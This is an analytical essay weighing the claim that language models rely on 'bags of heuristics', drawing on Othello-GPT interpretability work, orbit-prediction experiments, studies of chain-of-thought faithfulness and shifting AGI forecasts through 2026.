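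Interventions became simpler too. To change a disc's owner, the researchers added a fixed vector to the activity in each layer. When checked against the altered board, the network's list of legal moves had an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and conclude that they all learned the layout of the board.

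### How the network works out the board

In 2024, the student researchers whose phrase Mims borrowed set out to explain how Othello-GPT gets from a list of moves to a board. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* gives an example of the rules they found: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This rule is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have captured a line along that row, but it is wrong if the discs at B4 and C4 were never trapped. Other rules in later layers then correct the error.

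The students also looked at the second half of the task, which is to find the legal moves on a given board. A move is legal if it traps a line of discs, and there are 1,036 arrangements of such a line on the board. For about three-quarters of these, the students found a neuron in one of three layers that detected the arrangement almost perfectly, either alone or together with other arrangements that make the same move legal.

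They called the bag of heuristics a conjecture and their best guess, and said they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside the rules. They were also explaining how Othello-GPT computes its representation of the whole board, which earlier work had already found. The network apparently does this with a large number of local rules, so finding these rules didn't refute the earlier finding.

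The network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identifies all the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the full board becomes correct. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler test may be enough. But when they edited the represented board in late positions, the predicted moves still changed to match, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts at once.

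### Would a crisp algorithm look any different?

Readers of the students' report objected that even a network that had learned an exact algorithm would be expected to contain a bag of local rules, because a fast parallel version of an algorithm looks like a mass of unrelated checks.

Computer hardware provides an example. People add numbers from right to left and carry as they go, but a fast circuit can calculate every carry at once. Let *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* be the binary digits of the two numbers at position *j*, counted from the right. There is a carry into position *i* if, for some *j* to the right of *i*,

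*aⱼ* = *bⱼ* = 1, and at every position *k* between *j* and *i*, *aₖ* = 1 or *bₖ* = 1

The circuit checks every such case at once. An engineer who examined its parts one by one would find thousands of small tests and nothing like carrying, even though the circuit adds perfectly.

Neural networks have another reason to use partial rules. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a neuron had to be active only when two numbers sum to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two problems contain the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the neuron's combined input is the same for each pair of problems. If it is active for both correct sums, it must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The network therefore needs intermediate rules between the numbers and their total.

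Othello-GPT also has too few layers to track the board as a person would, by starting with the opening position and updating it after each move, up to 60 times. A transformer can't loop like this within a forward pass. Its result for the board after move 29 sits in a late layer, so the early layers at move 30 can't use it. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has eight.

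One way to tell a compiled algorithm from a jumble of rules is to ask whether a short description could generate all the rules. For the legality checks, it could. Combining every square with each of the eight directions and every length of enemy line that leaves room for a friendly disc at the end produces exactly 1,036 patterns. Each pattern is the official rule of Othello applied to one place on the board, not a rule of thumb, so it is misleading to call the neurons that detect these patterns heuristics.

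For the half of the task that involves working out who owns each disc, "bag of heuristics" still seems a fair description. The A4 rule is a guess that is sometimes wrong, so no one would put it in an exact algorithm. The shortage of layers explains why a network might use guesses and corrections, but an exact method might still fit into eight layers.

### The ten-by-ten board

Mitchell instead considers whether the rules could adapt to a different board. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she writes that Othello-GPT's rules are specific to one version of the game and couldn't easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. A person who knows Othello could start playing on the larger board at once.

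Testing this network on a larger board is unfair. Othello-GPT has one token for each of the 60 squares where players can move and none for the squares a larger board would add, so it couldn't receive those moves, however good its method. Similarly, a parallel adder built for eight-digit numbers can't add sixteen-digit ones, but nobody concludes that it lacks an algorithm.

But another version of the objection still holds. An engineer who understands the adder can design a larger one because they know the general recipe. Similarly, a person given the one-sentence recipe for Othello's legality checks can work out that it would produce 2,256 patterns on a ten-by-ten board. Nothing in the students' findings suggests that Othello-GPT contains such a recipe. It has the 1,036 patterns for the eight-by-eight board, or most of them, in separate neurons. It may well have learned the equivalent of an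 exact procedure for one board without learning the general recipe, which is roughly what Mitchell means when she doubts that its model is abstract.

A fairer experiment would use the ordinary board. Researchers could train a network only on games in which a certain kind of capture never occurs along one edge, then test whether it can handle that capture there. A network with only local rules should fail, even if it has learned the capture everywhere else on the board.

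Extending the answer to LLMs would be risky in either case. Nanda notes that Othello-GPT is probably much larger than its task requires, whereas language models always have more to learn than they have room for. When a network has spare capacity, training does little to favor one general rule over many local ones. Training should favor general rules more strongly in an LLM, but that doesn't mean the LLM ends up with them.

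### How the definition changes the verdict

Kenneth Li, who led the original Othello study, returned to the subject in 2025 with Viégas and Wattenberg, two of his collaborators on that study. The definition they proposed starts from what a simple function can extract from a network's activity, and the linear probes show that Othello-GPT meets this condition. The definition adds several other conditions that guard against trivial cases or make the finding more informative, and Othello-GPT's results on these vary.

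| Condition | What it requires | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the board directly from the moves | Met for who owns each disc, but not for whether a square is occupied |
| Emergent | No simple function can read the board from the network's output | Probably met, since the legal moves don't reveal the owner of every disc |
| Causal | Changing the represented board changes the output as predicted | Met, according to the interventions |
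| Causally complete | The represented board fully determines the output | Probably not met, given the shortcuts late in the game |

The first row shows why such conditions are useful. A square outside the centre is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, so a probe that detects occupied squares reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. Working out who owns a disc takes more computation than checking the list, so the evidence for a world model comes from probes that detect ownership.

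By this definition, Othello-GPT has a world model whether it computes the board with one procedure or thousands of local rules. Li and colleagues write in an appendix that, despite its internal world model, "the network uses a variety of brittle heuristics in its predictions". Mims treats world models and heuristics as rival explanations. Mitchell's definition gives him more support, because it also requires the model to be abstract and efficient. The Othello evidence mostly counts against such a model for ownership, where the network seems to rely on guesses and corrections. It is mixed for the legality checks, which follow from one short rule but seem to sit in separate neurons.

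The arithmetic studies can't settle the matter for LLMs, because a model that has to output a sum must represent that sum somewhere, and finding it inside the network wouldn't count as an emergent world model. Li and colleagues speculate that researchers can hope to find only local world models in general-purpose systems, each applying to a limited range of inputs. An LLM might then accurately track a chessboard but have no comparable model of a kitchen.

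## Does the mechanism tell us how far AI can go?

Even if LLMs run mostly on heuristics, it doesn't follow that they will stop improving or fall short of human ability. Mims draws that inference cautiously, saying only that performance "might be plateauing" and that the models' "inherent smarts might be leveling off" while work on refining them continues. He gives no date for AGI and no threshold for judging whether he was right.

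Mims already expected AI progress to slow before he wrote about heuristics, and the research on them gave him another reason. In a column from about a year earlier, summarised in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?* (Pethokoukis, 2024), he argued that progress was slowing because companies had already used most of the internet's text, and that the best models were converging on similar test scores.

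### The forecasts Mims doubted

Mims contrasts his doubts with three recent forecasts. He also recalls a failed forecast from 1970, when Marvin Minsky of MIT told Life magazine that a computer would match an average person's intelligence in "three to eight years".

According to Mims, Elon Musk claimed in 2024 that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2026. Whether it has depends on the definition. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that AGI is already here, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that people can't agree on what the term means. If AGI means doing better than people at nearly everything, Musk's prediction was too early.

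Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". He gave no date or definition, so the claim is almost impossible to prove wrong.

The most testable forecast came from Anthropic's chief security officer, who warned in the week of the column that "virtual employees" would be working in US companies within a year, by April 2026. By then, AI agents, which are LLM-based programs that carry out long tasks, had changed software engineering. Other work had changed less. In June 2026 To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal article that described AI in large companies as "everywhere and nowhere at once", because staff used it for summaries and first drafts but their jobs hadn't fundamentally changed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with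 staff, suppliers and paperwork, but these are experiments to test how well models handle messy work. The forecast was therefore at best partly right.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

The case for moving from heuristics to limits is that rules fitted to familiar data may fail on new problems, and good results on the familiar data give no warning of this. Vafa's team tested the idea on planets three months after the column appeared. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, start from the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later found the law behind the ellipses, which also answers questions that Kepler's work couldn't:

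*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between the sun and a planet, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly to output the force on a planet, including two true forces from each test orbit so that only the distance still varied. Then they searched for a formula that matched the transformer's answers.

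Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple comparison program, given the true masses and positions, recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. This result supports Mims's argument better than the taxi experiment does, because the second task directly tests whether the network can apply what it learned to a new question.

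In the same study, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves then learned to judge which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, while an identical network without the earlier training reached only 75.4%. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught the transformer something useful about the board, although other tests in the study showed that what it had learned was incomplete.

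Vafa and colleagues also tried three LLMs: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and ten force values, without being told the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most answers were poor. Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training text, so they either failed to recognize that it applied or made mistakes in hundreds of calculations, but the test is too small to show which.

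In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the orbit network's failure on how Vafa's team set up the task. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used the coordinates directly, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

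A transformer that could use the last 100 positions then represented the ellipses almost perfectly, as Kepler would have done. When the researchers let it use only the last two, it represented the gravitational force almost perfectly instead. The reason is visible in the approximate equation for the next position:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

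To predict the next position from only two, the network needs the acceleration, which gravity determines. With 100 positions, it can trace the ellipse and continue it, which gave more accurate predictions. Kepler's method worked better on the training task, so training did not favor Newton's law.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell had suggested that machines might need constraints like ours before they think more abstractly. Liu and colleagues' result is a small example of that, but they knew the answer in advance and chose the constraint to fit it. They also gave every sun the same mass. The suns in the original study varied in mass, which can't be worked out from two positions, so their method might fail on the original data. Their result still shows, as the taxi models did, that one kind of network can learn quite different methods depending on its training.

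### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell looks at LLMs themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. The title is a common term for abilities that vary in ways people's don't. For example, a model may solve an advanced mathematics problem and then fail an elementary one. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem asks how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, and mentions that five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but every model tested did substantially worse on problems like this.

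Mitchell also quotes Sutskever, who thinks that prediction leads to a world model but conceded in autumn 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

She distrusts the tests that companies use to show progress. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier answers. She adds that a job is more than a set of separate tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of them.

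Much of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced, so it can't show that the weakness is permanent. Mitchell writes that such failures haven't gone away as the systems have progressed, but the studies she describes tested older systems.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further than Mitchell. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argues that LLMs have "no explicit models of the world at all", since nobody can point to where an LLM stores all its information about a given person. This is the wrong test, because nobody could point to Othello-GPT's representation of the board either until researchers worked out how to read it.

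### Does the written reasoning matter?

One reply to Mims is that a forward pass is only part of the system. An LLM can write out steps, run code and check the results. Even if each pass relies on rough rules, many passes together might carry out an exact method. Reasoning models, which write a long "chain of thought" before they answer, are more accurate than ordinary LLMs on reasoning tasks.

It is less clear that the written steps are the reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several experiments on this. When Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Another team found that 30 to 60% of the steps written by openly available reasoning models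 had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

These results are a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer, but they don't show that the extra passes are useless. If up to 60% of the steps hardly matter, at least 40% do matter. And if dots can help, extra computation can help even when the text means nothing, which supports the reply to Mims.

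Kambhampati suspects that the steps a model writes out help it retrieve the right answer, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. He thinks models improve fastest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers during training, so the models don't need to learn a general method. His account is close to Mims's, but he accepts that the models get important results.

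Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that an earlier Apple study of reasoning models was "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of thought private. This secrecy hardly matters for a mathematical proof, which mathematicians can check, but it matters more when, as Mitchell points out, people need to trust an answer they can't verify.

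### From a failed puzzle to a general limit

Mims wrote about that Apple study in a later column, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", which Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?* dates to 13 June 2025. In the text that Bownds (2025) reposted in *AI 'The Illusion of Thinking'*, Mims returns to heuristics, writing that the debate begins with the implication that AIs create "a kind of spaghetti of simple rules" for situations in their training data. He reports that reasoning models suffered "complete accuracy collapse" on logic puzzles that a precocious child could solve with a little instruction.

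One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence of moves was correct.

Critics soon found ordinary explanations for much of the collapse. With around ten discs, models often described the general method instead of listing every move, noting that the list would be too long. The fifteen-disc solution was longer than the models could output. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models could also write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi, as most programmers would if asked for a thousand moves.

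Some of the criticism of the models still holds. Kambhampati thinks the study exposed a real limit on how many steps a model can follow reliably, though newer models have raised that limit. A system that makes mistakes in long procedures is harder to trust, whatever causes them. But this criticism is much narrower than the claim that LLMs can't reason.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made an argument of this kind in the late 1960s. They showed that a neural network with a single layer couldn't represent the simple logical rule that one of two things is true but not both, though networks with more layers can. Mims uses Minsky as a warning against optimism, but Minsky's work with Papert also shows that a limit on one simple system may tell us little about its successors.

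A critic who wanted to prove a lasting limit from a failed puzzle would have to show that the failure persists as models grow, gain tools and benefit from researchers' attempts to fix it, and explain why the same weakness doesn't stop the models from doing difficult work elsewhere. Mims does neither. The presence of heuristics doesn't rule out human-level ability either, since people probably use them too, as Mitchell grants.

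### Did progress stall?

The mechanism didn't tell us how far AI could go, at least in mathematics and programming. Quanta Magazine reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 mathematical problems.

Mitchell's warning about leaked answers doesn't apply to problems that nobody has solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart.

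Programming changed quickly too. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, models could complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, reversed his view two months later. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Crawshaw, in *Eight more months of agents*, thinks companies have gamed the public benchmarks and people should ignore them. He instead measures how much of his code AI can write, which rose from a quarter in February 2025 to nine-tenths a year later, though he still has to read all of it carefully.

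Some of the gains in many coding agents came from better software around the models. A defender of Mims could say these gains don't count against him, because he wrote of "inherent smarts". But Bubeck says the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning, without a separate program to check it.

Mims's June column claimed more narrowly that the latest models weren't improving at their earlier rate "in areas other than coding and mathematics". The results above don't refute that, because they come from those two fields. In July 2026, Wiblin judged the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first appears, partly because models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

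Expert opinion about AGI has shifted back and forth since the column. Around the start of 2026, Wiblin recorded a video about why many AI experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier, which fits Mims's doubts. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting again. These changes can't show whether Mims was right to doubt that AGI was near.

Mims may still be right about the mechanism. A model might find a proof with a vast stock of heuristics, a long search and a good way of discarding mistakes. To find out whether it does, researchers need experiments on the models' internal workings, not test scores. But the gains so far undermine his inference that a model built on heuristics must soon reach a limit. Either LLMs run on heuristics and have made these gains anyway, or they don't and his reason for expecting a limit disappears.

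### What Mims said later

In January 2026, Mims's *Our AI Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* described abilities that users were still discovering in existing models. For example, users could write a small program that repeatedly asks Anthropic's coding agent to improve its own code. Mims reported that this could produce finished programs without human help. He still didn't see AI "turning into a superhuman intelligence that replaces workers". The publisher's description of his book *How to AI*, which came out the same month, calls AI "merely software" that is great at some things and, "at least right now", terrible at others.

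In a March 2026 interview, *What's the best way to adapt to AI?*, IT Brew asked Mims whether companies would use AI to replace the software they pay for. Mims returned to the phrase "This time it's different", which he had quoted from Altman in the original column, and said that technology is "never fundamentally different, not on the time scale of a few years". He also compared transformers to a swarm, in which many simple parts communicate and produce something more capable, though he called this "quasi-speculation".

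Mims does not return to bags of heuristics or the plateau in either the January column or the interview. But he told IT Brew that AI could greatly increase a skilled hacker's ability to break into a company, because the work takes persistence. He said the systems "don't have to be very smart as long as they can be tireless".
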